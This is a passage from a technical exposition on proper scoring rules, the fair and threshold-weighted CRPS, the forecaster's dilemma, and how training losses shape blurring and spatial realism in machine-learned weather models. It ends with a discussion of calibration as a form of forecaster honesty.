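But the correction can also leave a large error unpenalized. Suppose the temperature turns out to be 15 degrees, and one of two members predicted exactly 15 while the other predicted 40. The average error is 12.5, the credit for spread is also 12.5, and the fair CRPS is zero. It would still be zero if the second member had predicted −60. The same thing happens in an ensemble of any size when all members but one match the outcome, and the loss then does nothing to correct the remaining member. Lang and colleagues warn that this becomes more likely when developers save computing time by storing numbers at low precision, presumably because rounding makes exact matches more common.

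Their solution was to blend the two formulas:

almost fair CRPS = α × fair CRPS + (1 − α) × ordinary CRPS.

They set α to 0.95. In the example the ordinary CRPS is 6.25, so the almost fair version gives a penalty of 0.05 × 6.25, or about 0.31, and the penalty grows as the stray member moves further away. The drawback is a slight bias towards narrow ensembles.

Fairness also requires the members to be independent draws from the forecast distribution. In AIFS-CRPS they are, because each member runs separately with its own random noise. When members are adjusted in the light of one another, the fair CRPS can reward the wrong forecast. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* (Roberts, 2026) shows this for methods that correct a finished ensemble. One method moves members towards or away from the ensemble average. Roberts worked out which adjustment minimises the expected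 fair CRPS when the original ensemble is already perfectly reliable and so needs no correction. With three members, and equal variance in the predictable and unpredictable parts of the weather, that adjustment multiplies the spread by about 2.4. A neural network that shared information between members also produced ensembles that were too wide, while their scores seemed to improve. A network that corrected each member separately avoided the problem, even when Roberts trained it on three members and applied it to 100.

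### A proper rule for every convex curve

There are infinitely many proper scoring rules, and Gneiting and Raftery give a recipe for essentially all of them. They treat scores as rewards, so higher is better. For a yes-or-no event, let G(p) be the expected reward for reporting p when p is the true probability. The rule is proper exactly when G is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards, and the rewards are

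G(p) + (1 − p) × G′(p) if the event happens, and
G(p) − p × G′(p) if it doesn't,

where G′(p) is the slope of the graph at p. It is strictly proper if the graph also has no straight stretches.

If the true probability is p but the report is q, the expected reward is G(q) + G′(q) × (p − q). This is the height, at p, of the tangent to the curve of G at q. Because G is convex, its curve never falls below this tangent, so no report has a higher expected reward than G(p), the expected reward for reporting p itself. For the Brier score, G(p) is −p(1 − p), a shallow U. For the log score, it is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), a deeper U that becomes extremely steep near 0 and 1. The theorem also covers forecasts with many possible outcomes, with G as a convex function of the whole distribution.

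Any convex curve therefore yields a proper rule, and propriety alone gives no reason to choose one curve over another.

### When proper rules disagree

The choice of scoring rule matters because real models don't report the true probabilities exactly. Every proper rule gives the true probabilities the best expected score, but proper rules can rank two wrong forecasts differently. Suppose the true probability of a flood is 0.01, forecaster A reports 0.001 and forecaster B reports 0.03. The table shows how much expected score each forecaster loses compared with reporting 0.01, and what two users would do.

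| | A reports 0.001 | B reports 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Excess Brier score | **0.000081** | 0.0004 |
| Excess log score | 0.0141 | **0.0092** |
| User with threshold 0.005, who should act | Doesn't act | **Acts** |
| User with threshold 0.02, who shouldn't act | **Doesn't act** | Acts |

A is closer to the truth in absolute terms and has the better Brier score. B is three times too high while A is ten times too low, so B is closer in relative terms, and it has the better log score. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, and that this is unavoidable.

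Each forecast causes losses for one of the users. If each user can prevent damage of 200,000, the expected damage without protection is 2,000 a day. The user with the 0.005 threshold could prevent it for 1,000, but following A's forecast means not acting, which costs an extra 1,000 a day on average. The user with the 0.02 threshold would have to pay 4,000 for protection, so acting on B's forecast wastes 2,000 a day on average. The river authority, with its threshold of 0.05, makes the right decision with either forecast.

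Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. Suppose an event has a probability of 1 in 10, and one forecaster always reports 0 while another reports 1 in 4. The forecaster who reports 0 gets the better Brier score, although the event regularly happens. Jewson finds this clearly wrong and recommends the log score, which gives a forecast of 0 an infinite penalty if the event happens. The intuition is strong for anyone who would suffer badly from an unexpected event. But users whose probability threshold for acting is between 0.1 and 0.25 shouldn't act on a 1 in 10 chance. The forecast of 0 leads them to the right decision, and the forecast of 1 in 4 leads them to the wrong one.

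In training, the choice of proper rule may matter less than these examples suggest. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models to scale-aware scoring*, trained versions of one ECMWF model on the almost fair CRPS and on two kinds of energy score. Forecast skill was broadly similar on standard measures, with somewhat larger differences in the tropics. But those measures average over ordinary weather, so they may not reveal much about events with a probability of 1%.

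### Scores as averages over users

The Brier and log scores can rank forecasters differently because they give different weights to different users. In a simple model of flood forecasting, there is one user for every decision threshold c between 0 and 1, and each can pay c to avoid a loss of 1 if a flood comes. Users act if the forecast probability q exceeds their threshold. If the flood comes, users with thresholds above q haven't acted, and each is worse off by 1 − c than with perfect foresight. Over thresholds from q to 1, these excess losses add up to (1 − q)²/2. If no flood comes, users with thresholds below q have each wasted c, which adds up to q²/2. Doubling these totals gives the Brier score.

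*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) defines regret as the amount by which a user is worse off. The Brier score weights regret equally at every threshold c, while the log score weights it by 1/(c(1 − c)). That weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, about 51 at 0.02 and about 201 at 0.005. The log score therefore puts more weight on people for whom a missed event is far worse than a precaution. In the example, A misleads users with thresholds between 0.001 and 0.01, and B misleads those with thresholds between 0.01 and 0.03. A has the better Brier score because the second range is wider, but the log score gives the first range much more weight.

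Schervish proved in 1989 that essentially every proper rule for yes-or-no events is a weighted sum of this kind. In Gneiting and Raftery's version of the theorem, the rule is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds gets some weight. The weight at each threshold is the curvature of G at that point. Choosing a proper scoring rule therefore amounts to deciding whose decisions count and how much, even if the developer picked the rule only for convenience.

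Accuracy puts all the weight on the threshold 0.5, which treats a false alarm and a missed event as equally bad. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no predictions at two of them, and few papers used the Brier or log score. Medical researchers have criticized the Brier score for the opposite reason, because it counts thresholds no doctor would consider. If doctors would order a biopsy at a risk somewhere between 5% and 20%, the score should not count a threshold of 90%. Flores and colleagues derive versions of the Brier and log scores that average regret only over such a range.

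### Training for one decision

If a developer can narrow the weights to a range, it could go further and put all of them on one threshold. The loss for each day would then equal the river authority's bill, which is 10,000 if the forecast leads it to close the gate, 200,000 if the gate is open and a flood comes, and nothing otherwise.

A good argument for training on the bill is that a model of limited size will make errors somewhere, and this training concentrates its capacity on avoiding the errors that cost money. The comparison of A and B shows that a general score can rank the worse forecaster for a particular user higher. Gneiting and Raftery also recommend fitting the score to the problem, as Fissler and Ziegel do for single-number forecasts. Jewson accepts the approach for users who can fully specify their decision in advance.

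The first objection to scoring forecasts by the authority's bill is that other people may not be able to use them. The bill depends only on whether the forecast is above or below 5%, so forecasts of 6% and 90% have the same loss. The resulting numbers needn't be meaningful as probabilities, and the landowner downstream, whose threshold is 50%, couldn't use them. The authority couldn't use them either if shipping costs doubled and its threshold rose to 10%. Flores and colleagues argue that uncertainty about thresholds is normal in areas such as medicine and criminal justice.

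Training on the bill is also awkward. The bill changes only when a forecast crosses 5%, so most small changes to the parameters have no effect on it, and training gets no signal about which way to adjust them. Developers would need to replace the bill with a smooth approximation, whose minimum may lie elsewhere. A general proper rule provides a signal from every case, and a model that gets close to the true probabilities also supports good decisions at every threshold. Flores and colleagues cite earlier research concluding that users get the greatest net benefit from ordinary training followed by recalibration, which adjusts stated probabilities to match observed frequencies.

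A developer who expects most users to have thresholds between 1% and 20% can give that range most of the weight and every other threshold a little. By Schervish's theorem, the rule remains strictly proper, so the model's forecasts should still be usable as probabilities. Training on the bill alone makes most sense when one organisation runs both the model and the gate, its costs are stable, and the model is too small to be accurate everywhere.

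### The forecaster's dilemma

People also care more about some outcomes than others, and usually look at forecasts most closely after a disaster. In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in 2012 for failing to warn the public, and Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses this case to introduce a general problem: if people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy.

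If a forecaster gives a flood probability q, the Brier score on days with a flood is (1 − q)², so a forecaster scored only on those days should always report 1. Lerch and colleagues showed that the problem extends to forecasts of numbers by simulating 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise. A "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part and the size of the noise. An "extremist" knew the same but added 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes to every forecast. Over all cases, the perfect forecaster had an average CRPS of 0.46 and the extremist 2.05, where lower is better. On only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with 0.79 against 0.96. The log score gave the same reversal. The reversal disappeared when the outcomes were highly predictable, because the perfect forecaster then predicted most of the extremes.

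The proof takes any proper rule S and multiplies it by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome. If outcomes have the true density g(y), the expected penalty for a forecast F is

∫ w(y) × g(y) × S(F, y) dy.

Up to a constant factor, this is the expected penalty under S if outcomes had a density proportional to w(y) × g(y). Since S is proper, the best report is that altered density rather than g. If w is 1 for extreme outcomes and 0 for all others, the best report assigns probability 1 to an extreme outcome. Weighting squared errors by demand moved the shop's best forecast from 13 to 79 for the same reason.

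Developers can inflate a model's forecasts through its training data. Suppose they include every flood day ten times to improve flood forecasts. Among mornings when the true probability of a flood is 1%, floods would then make up (10 × 0.01) / (10 × 0.01 + 0.99), or 9.2%, of the training examples. A model trained on this data with a strictly proper loss would learn to report 9.2%. The river authority would close its gate on mornings when it should leave it open, unless someone converted the probabilities back.

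Grouping cases by outcome is misleading even without weights. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, describes a supermarket that checks its sales forecasts for products that sold nothing on a given day. Every forecast of average sales was above zero, so all of them look too high, however good the forecaster was. The best-selling products tend to look under-forecast for the same reason. Tichy recommends grouping by forecast instead. Products forecast to sell ten units should then sell close to ten on average.

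Selecting cases by forecast is safe when checking a single forecaster but can distort a comparison between forecasters. In *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, Taggart (2021) imagines a weather agency that compares two rainfall systems only on hours when at least one of them predicts 20 millimetres or more. If one system's forecast is below 20, the other's operators can sometimes gain by forecasting 20 so that the hour counts. If only one system's forecasts determine which hours count, its operators can avoid the comparison by keeping their forecasts below 20.

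A sound way to emphasise extremes is to put the weight on thresholds and not on outcomes. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

∫ w(x) × (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

With w(x) equal to 1 above 20 millimetres and 0 below, the score adds up the Brier scores for the questions "Will rainfall stay below 20 millimetres?", "Will it stay below 21?" and so on. Each of these Brier scores is proper, so any sum of them with non-negative weights is proper too. Every day counts, including dry ones, so a forecaster who often predicts downpours that don't come gets a worse score. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, this score restored the perfect forecaster's lead over the extremist, at 0.018 against 0.575 (lower is better).

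It also gave 0.019 to a forecaster who knew only the long-run distribution, barely worse than the perfect forecaster. Setting most of the weights to zero discards information, so two forecasts that differ only below 20 millimetres get the same score. Lerch and colleagues also tested how reliably different scores identify the true distribution as better than another forecast. For extremes far out in the tail, the ordinary log score was right much more often than the weighted scores. An agency that wants to know which system is better overall may therefore learn more from an unweighted score, even if its main concern is heavy rain.

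Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious repair for forecasts of a single number, but Taggart later found one. Taggart's method splits squared error into parts, one for each range of values, and reporting the mean remains the best strategy under every part. In an example with simulated data, two systems had almost the same squared error overall, but the split showed that one was significantly better for values below 10 and the other for values above 10.

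## When minimising the loss gives the wrong behaviour: the case of weather models

Forecasting the mean minimises expected squared error, so a weather model trained well on this loss will forecast the average outcome at every point. A map of these averages doesn't look like real weather, because if a storm might pass over either of two counties, the map shows a weak disturbance over both. The first machine-learned weather models had this fault. Researchers have spent several years measuring and repairing it, so it is an unusually well documented case of a model minimising its loss without doing what its makers wanted.

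### The double penalty

Suppose a storm raises the wind by 10 metres per second in one cell of a forecast grid. A forecast that has the storm at full strength but one cell too far east is wrong by 10 in two cells, for a total squared error of 200. A forecast with no storm is wrong in only one cell and scores 100. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because the misplaced storm is penalised once where the storm was and again where it wasn't. If the storm is equally likely to hit either cell, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error raises the wind by 5 in each, which scores 50 either way but never shows a full-strength storm, even when one is certain to come.

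Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, work out how much a forecast should be weakened to minimise squared error. Let Y be the actual departure of the wind from its usual value, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The forecast X also has a mean of 0, with standard deviation s and correlation ρ with the truth. The expected squared error is

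E(X − Y)² = s² + 1 − 2sρ = (s − ρ)² + 1 − ρ².

Multiplying every forecast by the same positive number changes s but not ρ, so a model can adjust the strength of its forecasts without making them more informative. The error is smallest when s = ρ. The table shows the results for a correlation of 0.6 and bell-shaped distributions.

| | Standard deviation | Expected squared error | How often it exceeds 2 |
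|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecasting the usual value | 0 | 1.00 | Never |
| Blurred forecast | 0.6 | **0.64** | 0.04% |
| Forecast with realistic variation | 1 | 0.80 | 2.3% |
| Reality | 1 | | 2.3% |

Winds more than two standard deviations above normal occur about once in 44 cases, but the blurred forecast predicts them about once in 2,300. It still scores better than a forecast with realistic variation. When the correlation between forecast and outcome is below 0.5, the forecast with realistic variation scores worse than one that always predicts the usual value.

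The blurred forecast is right about averages. When it predicts a departure of 1, the outcomes average 1, but when the realistic forecast predicts a departure of 1, they average only 0.6. The blurred forecast therefore suits someone who needs the expected wind, but it can mislead people who treat the map as a picture of the coming weather or compare its values with a danger level.

More data or a larger network can raise the correlation, which makes the best forecast sharper. But some of the weather several days ahead will remain unpredictable, so the correlation stays below 1 and minimising squared error still produces forecasts that vary too little.

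### Accurate tracks and weak storms

Any weather map can be written as a sum of waves of different lengths, and its power spectrum shows how much of the variation each wavelength contributes. The derivation applies to each wavelength separately. Small features are harder to predict than large ones, so they fade most, and they fade more as the forecast extends further ahead.

Subich and colleagues saw this happen during the training of a coarse version of GraphCast. For temperature waves about 400 km long, the ratio of forecast to real wave strength closely followed the correlation between the forecast and real waves. The model first smoothed these waves away, then restored part of their strength as it learned to predict them. The full model has a grid spacing of about 30 km, but by day five its forecasts had lost a quarter of the real energy at wavelengths of about 1,250 km. Subich and colleagues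 call the wavelength at which this much energy is lost the model's effective resolution.

Blurring affects a storm's predicted strength more than its predicted position. Five days before Hurricane Ian in September 2022, GraphCast placed the storm within about 125 km of its true position but made it far too weak. Wind patterns thousands of kilometres across steer a hurricane, and the model predicts those well, but the hurricane itself is small enough to blur. Temperature near the ground shows little blurring because it depends heavily on elevation, which the model always receives as an input. Anyone who checked only temperatures and storm tracks could have missed the blurring.

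When trained on squared error, ECMWF's model AIFS also lost fine detail between day one and day ten of its forecasts. Lang and colleagues add that models of this kind still gave useful forecasts, including of many extreme events. Some later models have the same problem. In *GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (2026), models trained on squared error to predict satellite images of cloud produced smoother images at three hours ahead than at one, mainly at scales below 100 km.

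### A loss that stops rewarding blur

One remedy keeps the single forecast map and changes the loss. At a given wavelength, let a be the strength of the forecast waves, b the strength of the real ones, and c the correlation between them. Squared error then splits into two parts:

squared error = (a − b)² + 2ab(1 − c).

The first part penalises waves of the wrong strength and the second penalises waves in the wrong place. A model can reduce the second part without improving its placement, simply by making a smaller. Subich and colleagues closed this loophole by replacing ab with the larger of a² and b²:

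adjusted error = (a − b)² + 2 × max(a², b²) × (1 − c).

With b = 1 and c = 0.6, the blurred forecast now scores 0.16 + 0.80 = 0.96 and the realistic one scores 0 + 0.80 = 0.80, so the ranking reverses.

Subich and colleagues fine-tuned GraphCast on the adjusted loss, which took about 26 days of computing on a single graphics processor, compared with about a year to train a model of similar size from scratch. For tropical cyclones in the summer of 2022, the original model's storms became weaker the further ahead it forecast. The fine-tuned model's storms stayed about as strong as those in the analyses it started from, and its position errors were no larger. To rule out the extra training as the cause, they repeated the training schedule with ordinary squared error, and the forecasts remained too smooth.

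They report that effective resolution improved from 1,250 km to 160 km, but the two figures describe different faults. The original model had too little variation below 1,250 km. The new one has no comparable loss of detail, but its long forecasts have too much variation below about 160 km. Rain forecasts improved only slightly at long lead times and got worse at short ones. Rain is patchy and never negative, so a sum of waves describes it poorly.

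Each wave also stretches across the whole map, so a loss based on waves controls the amount of fine detail better than its location. In October 2026, Chappell, Arana and colleagues at the UK's Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute tested an alternative in *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models*. They applied the same adjustment to wavelets, short ripples that each cover only a small area, and compared three versions of a model that forecasts UK weather on a 1.5 km grid. The wavelet version came closest to the real spectrum. Its errors at individual weather stations were slightly larger than those of the squared-error version, but it generally did better on scores that allowed for small displacements by considering the grid points around each station. All three versions underpredicted the heaviest rain.

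Fine detail can also be false. In *Vernier* (2026), a November study of winds at scales below a kilometre, the model with the best wind-speed error had learned to copy patterns from one of its inputs into its predicted winds. On flat ground, that input explained 71% of the detail the model added at scales of 200 to 800 metres. The makers added a penalty for excess variation at fine scales. The loss had favoured too much detail, whereas squared error on larger maps favours too little.

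A single forecast map can be perfectly realistic and still predict most extremes at the wrong times. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, the realistic forecast exceeds two standard deviations as often as reality does, but only about 24% of those warnings come true. A user deciding whether to act on a particular day therefore needs a probability.

### Training an ensemble

An ensemble trained on the CRPS provides a probability. In the same example, the predictable part of the wind has a standard deviation of 0.6 and the unpredictable part 0.8. On a day when the predictable part is 1.2, a model trained on squared error reports 1.2, well below the danger level of 2. The members of a good ensemble scatter around 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.8, so about 16% of them exceed 2. If exceeding that level meant a flood, the river authority would close the gate, because 16% is above its 5%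 threshold.

Each member looks poor on its own, with an expected squared error of 1.28, which is worse than always forecasting the usual value. But the average of many members approaches the blurred forecast, and its error approaches 0.64, so users who want the mean can still get it.

Lang and colleagues found that the members of AIFS-CRPS kept realistic variation to day ten, without visible blurring, and that the ensemble outperformed ECMWF's physics-based one for most variables up to about two weeks ahead. They also had to remove a source of false detail. The model predicts changes from the previous map, so to move a storm it must exactly cancel the storm at its old position. Small errors in this cancellation leave traces that build up. They therefore smoothed the previous map before adding the predicted change, so the network had to generate the fine detail anew at each step.

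### What a score at each point leaves open

AIFS-CRPS calculated the CRPS separately at each point and averaged the results, so its loss did not determine which spatial patterns the model should forecast. In the same way, separate daily forecasts did not determine the builder's chance of two dry days.

Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025), in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, demonstrate this with sine waves. The "truth" is a wave of a certain length in a random position, and the forecast is an ensemble of eight waves in random positions. Over 4,000 trials, the pointwise score was the same whatever the length of the forecast waves, because a randomly placed wave has the same distribution of values at any single point whether long or short. When they separated the waves into three ranges of scale and scored each range, forecasts with the correct wavelength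 scored best.

They then trained two versions of AIFS-CRPS. One used the pointwise score, and the other used the sum of two scores, one for a smoothed map and one for the detail that smoothing removed. Their standard skill scores over 2019 were almost identical, but the pointwise version had more fine variation than the real atmosphere, visible as wobbles in contour lines that should have been smooth. The two-scale version was much closer to reality and needed little extra computing.

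### Learning whole maps by removing noise

Google's GenCast, a diffusion model, avoids the pointwise problem by learning the distribution of whole maps. During training, the network receives the two preceding states and the real next map with random noise mixed in, and learns to recover the clean map. To make a forecast, it starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. Different starting noise produces different ensemble members.

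Subich and colleagues point out that GenCast's training loss is also squared error. Its final map is still sharp because the network predicts from different evidence, which includes a noisy version of the map. When the noise is heavy, the best prediction is a blurred average. As the noise is removed, the partly cleaned map shows where each storm is, and the average of the clean maps consistent with it becomes sharp. The process therefore fixes one position for the storm first and then fills in the detail.

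GenCast was the first machine-learned model to clearly outperform ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, but it uses a lot of computing time because each forecast step requires many passes through the network. In *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution*, Choi and Hong (2026) timed a 15-day forecast for one GenCast member at 37.5 minutes. Their own model took 36 seconds on the same processor.

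### How FGN learned patterns from a pointwise score

Google DeepMind returned to the pointwise CRPS to train its next model, FGN. The sine-wave argument shows that this loss does not guarantee realistic patterns. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) point out in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* that even a separate model for each location could minimise the CRPS everywhere, while capturing no relation between locations.

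FGN nevertheless did better than GenCast on almost every test. Its CRPS was lower for 99.9% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time, by 6.5% on average. It also did better on quantities that depend on spatial patterns, by 8.7% for area averages and 7.5% for area maximums. Its tropical cyclone tracks three days ahead were about as accurate as GenCast's two days ahead. A smaller version with no training on multi-step forecasts still beat GenCast on nearly every measure, so this design needed only the pointwise loss to do better.

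The likely reason is how randomness enters the network. All the differences between members of one FGN model at a given step come from 32 random numbers that affect every location through the same parameters, so the 87 million output values can't vary independently from place to place. Alet and colleagues speculate that the easiest way for such a network to get every local distribution right is to learn how places vary together. AIFS-CRPS uses separate random numbers for each location, which may help to explain its excess of fine detail.

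This restriction has side effects. Some FGN forecasts contain faint honeycomb patterns that match the mesh on which the network computes, mainly in humidity fields that had little weight in the loss. Alet and colleagues suspect that 32 numbers may be slightly too few. One of their training runs also produced a model with unstable forecasts. They found the problem by inspecting the model's power spectra, then replaced the model.

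### ECMWF's comparison of scale-aware scores

If a network's design can supply what the loss leaves out, we need to know how much a better loss would add. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield, 2026) is the July comparison that found broadly similar skill across scoring rules. Lang and colleagues also trained twelve smaller models to see how different losses shape the spectrum.

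The pointwise CRPS controlled fine variation poorly, as expected. The energy score for whole maps did no better. It is strictly proper, but a strictly proper score can still give a particular error a tiny penalty, and errors in small ripples contribute far less to the distance between two maps than errors in large weather systems.

Every loss that scored different scales separately gave more realistic spectra, but the weights mattered more than the method of separating the scales. Adding a score on the waves helped only partly. Once the researchers also gave the wavelength bands and variables different weights, the results looked much like those of the multi-scale losses. Their models were small, coarse and briefly trained, and they warn that larger ones might depend less on the choice of loss. ECMWF's operational AIFS ensemble now uses a multi-scale loss.

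### New models in autumn 2026

Google has kept the pointwise score in WeatherNext 3, presented in September (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, *WeatherNext 3*, 2026). The model uses the FGN approach to produce a new 64-member forecast every hour. Rasp and colleagues had to correct two other gaps between the training loss and what they wanted. One was that ensembles tend to be too narrow, because a model learns how widely to spread its members from its errors on training data, which are smaller than its errors on new weather. To widen the spread, they switch off random parts of the network, the same parts for every member during training but different parts for each member in a real forecast.

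The other gap was geographic. Part of the loss compares forecasts with readings from weather stations, and the model developed strong biases in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. Adding 2,000 random locations for each hour of data, with values taken from the gridded analysis, greatly reduced the biases without worsening forecasts for stations held back from training.

Choi and Hong's model, Astra, handles spatial structure differently. A frozen copy of the model processes both the forecast maps and the real ones, and the loss applies the CRPS to the copy's internal features as well as to the maps. Each feature combines several variables and neighbouring places, so the loss now penalises errors in the relations between them. In a smaller test network, adding the feature term reduced the ordinary CRPS by 3.0% for the same training time. The full model matches GenCast's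 average skill with 9.8% of the training compute. However, nobody chose these features for their importance to users, and the loss can penalise an error in spatial structure only if the copy's features reflect it.

Park, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting*, left the desired forecast unchanged and made it easier to learn. They found that models trained on the CRPS to forecast three or five days ahead in one step began to overfit, improving on the training data while getting worse on other data. They also trained the network to remove noise from noisy versions of the future map, as in a diffusion model, but scored the results with the CRPS. In a network based on FGN, this reduced the error by 9.4% at three days ahead, but by only 0.8% at twelve hours.

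### A new specification or better optimisation

We can sort these remedies by what each loss would produce if a model minimised it perfectly, with unlimited data and no restrictions from the network's design.

| Training method | Output of a perfect minimiser |
|---|---|
| Squared error | The average map |
| Adjusted spectral or wavelet loss | One map with about the right variation at each scale |
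| CRPS at each point | The right distribution at each point, in any spatial pattern |
| CRPS at each point, on several scales | The right distribution at each point for each scale |
| Energy score | The right distribution of whole maps, one variable at a time |
| Diffusion | The right distribution of whole maps, all variables together |
| CRPS with added denoising practice | The same as CRPS at each point |

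Moving from squared error to any other row changes the specification, and no amount of extra training on squared error could do that. Park and colleagues' method only optimises an existing specification better. FGN's restricted noise does neither. The loss permits any spatial pattern, but the network's design makes realistic ones easier to learn. A redesigned network could therefore lose them without any change in the score it was trained on.

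The distinction is less clear for real models. The energy score specifies more than the pointwise CRPS, but ECMWF's models learned no better spectra from it. Weights on different scales, like the weights on variables in the AIFS loss, need not change the best forecast, but they do change which errors a limited model leaves uncorrected. In its comparison, ECMWF estimated the weights from the data to the right order of magnitude and did not tune them.

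## Calibration as a form of honesty, and how to measure it

A good ensemble gives the river authority a probability of flooding. The authority can take that number at face value if the forecasts are calibrated, so that floods come on about 10% of the mornings with a 10% forecast. People often treat calibration as a form of honesty, because a calibrated forecast means what it appears to mean. But calling a forecaster honest could mean three different things.

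### Three claims about an honest forecaster

A forecaster is sincere if its reports match its own estimates, which is roughly what Murphy called consistency. It is calibrated if its reports match observed frequencies, and neutral if nobody chose the reports for their effect on the people who receive them.

Suppose the authority hires a consultant who can tell apart two equally common kinds of morning, one with a 2% chance of a flood and the other with an 18% chance. The consultant wants the gate closed as often as possible, and so reports 10% every morning. Floods come on 10% of mornings overall, so the reports are perfectly calibrated, but they are neither sincere nor neutral. The authority, whose threshold is 5%, closes the gate every morning at a cost of 10,000 a day. With the true estimates, it would leave the gate open on the 2% mornings, when the expected damage is 4,000, and its average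 cost would fall to 7,000 a day.

Reports can also be sincere and neutral but badly calibrated. Another consultant believes the probability of a flood is 18%, reports 18% and has no stake in the gate, but floods come on only 6% of the mornings with that forecast.

A calibration test compares reports with outcomes, so it can't show whether a forecaster is sincere or neutral. Checking sincerity means looking for evidence of an estimate that differs from the report. For most forecasting models the output is the only estimate anyone can read, but the published forecast can differ from it if staff or software adjust the output before publication. Checking neutrality requires knowing how someone arrived at the published number.

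### Calibration and sharpness

For a yes-or-no event, calibration means that

probability of the event, given a report of r = r, for every r the forecaster uses.

For a forecast of a number, the calibration test applies to quantiles. For example, an 80% interval from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile should contain 80% of outcomes.

Sharpness is the concentration of the forecasts themselves, whatever happens afterwards. Probabilities near 0 or 1 are sharp, and so are narrow intervals. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, point out that a forecaster who always reports the base rate, the long-run frequency of rain, is calibrated but not sharp. They also use a standard formula that splits the Brier score into three parts:

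Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − resolution.

Uncertainty is b(1 − b), which depends only on the base rate of rain, b, so no forecaster can change it. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each report and the frequency of rain after that report. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the base rate, so it measures how well the reports separate wet days from dry ones.

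Take 100 days with rain on 30 of them. Rain falls on 24 of the 40 days that look threatening and on 6 of the other 60.

| Forecaster | Report on 40 threatening days | Report on 60 other days | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| Calibrated and informed | 60% | 10% | 0 | 0.060 | **0.150** |
| Overconfident | 80% | 10% | 0.016 | 0.060 | 0.166 |

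Only the overconfident forecaster fails a calibration test, yet their forecasts are much more useful than the base rate. A reader who knows the forecaster's record can treat "80%" as 60% and recover the best forecast in the table. That reader can't improve a constant 30% in the same way, because it is identical on threatening and ordinary days.

### The case for calling calibration honesty

A person is honest when they say what they believe, and it isn't clear that a weather model believes anything. But people value honesty largely because it lets them rely on what they are told, and a model's users need to rely on its output in the same way. If it consistently rains on only 5% of the days when the model forecasts a 20% chance of rain, the forecasts mislead people whether or not anyone intended them to.

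Calibration also protects users. Floods come on a fraction r of the mornings when a calibrated model reports r, so closing the gate whenever r exceeds 5% is the cheapest policy that relies on the report alone. The same holds for every other threshold. Users don't have to know how the model works or correct its numbers first. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, think most people take rain forecasts at face value and few would know how to correct them.

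Outsiders can also run the test, since it needs only a list of forecasts and outcomes. They can therefore hold a company accountable for miscalibration, such as small probabilities that are four times too high, even if the company keeps its model secret.

This is a good case for treating calibration as one part of honesty. Calibration covers what a forecaster's numbers mean but not the information the forecaster leaves out. The consultant who reports 10% every morning passes a calibration test, just as a witness can say nothing false and still omit what matters.

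### Passing the test without knowledge

A forecaster must know the base rate to report it, but Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can become calibrated without any prior knowledge of the events it predicts.

Forecasting can be modeled as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather. A forecaster who follows a fixed rule loses, because the opponent can work out each forecast in advance, make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%, and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then at least 50 percentage points away from the observed frequency of rain. But if the forecaster may pick forecasts partly at random, the stated and observed frequencies can come as close together as anyone likes, whatever weather the opponent chooses.

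Later researchers found simpler proofs, one of which uses a list of allowed forecasts, such as every whole percentage from 0% to 100%. For each value, the forecaster keeps a tally of how many more or fewer rainy days have followed than the value implied. If some value has a tally near zero, the forecaster uses it. Otherwise there must be two neighbours, say 40% and 41%, with too much rain after the lower one and too little after the higher one, because it can't rain too rarely after a forecast of 0% or too often after a forecast of 100%. The forecaster picks one of the two at random, favouring the one whose tally is closer to zero. Rain then worsens the tally if the forecast was 40% and improves it if the forecast was 41%, and a dry day does the reverse. With the right odds, the expected effects nearly cancel whatever the weather does, so the tallies grow much more slowly than the number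 of days.

Foster and Vohra's method is slow. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) reports that its total error over T days grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3). The bound on the average error is therefore proportional to 1/T^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many days.

An ignorant forecaster can still pass when the inspector adds more tests, such as checking calibration separately on Mondays, after wet days, or on any other subset that a computer could pick out. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* shows that such a forecaster can pass all the tests at once if they know the list, although no computer could carry out the strategy for passing every computable test.

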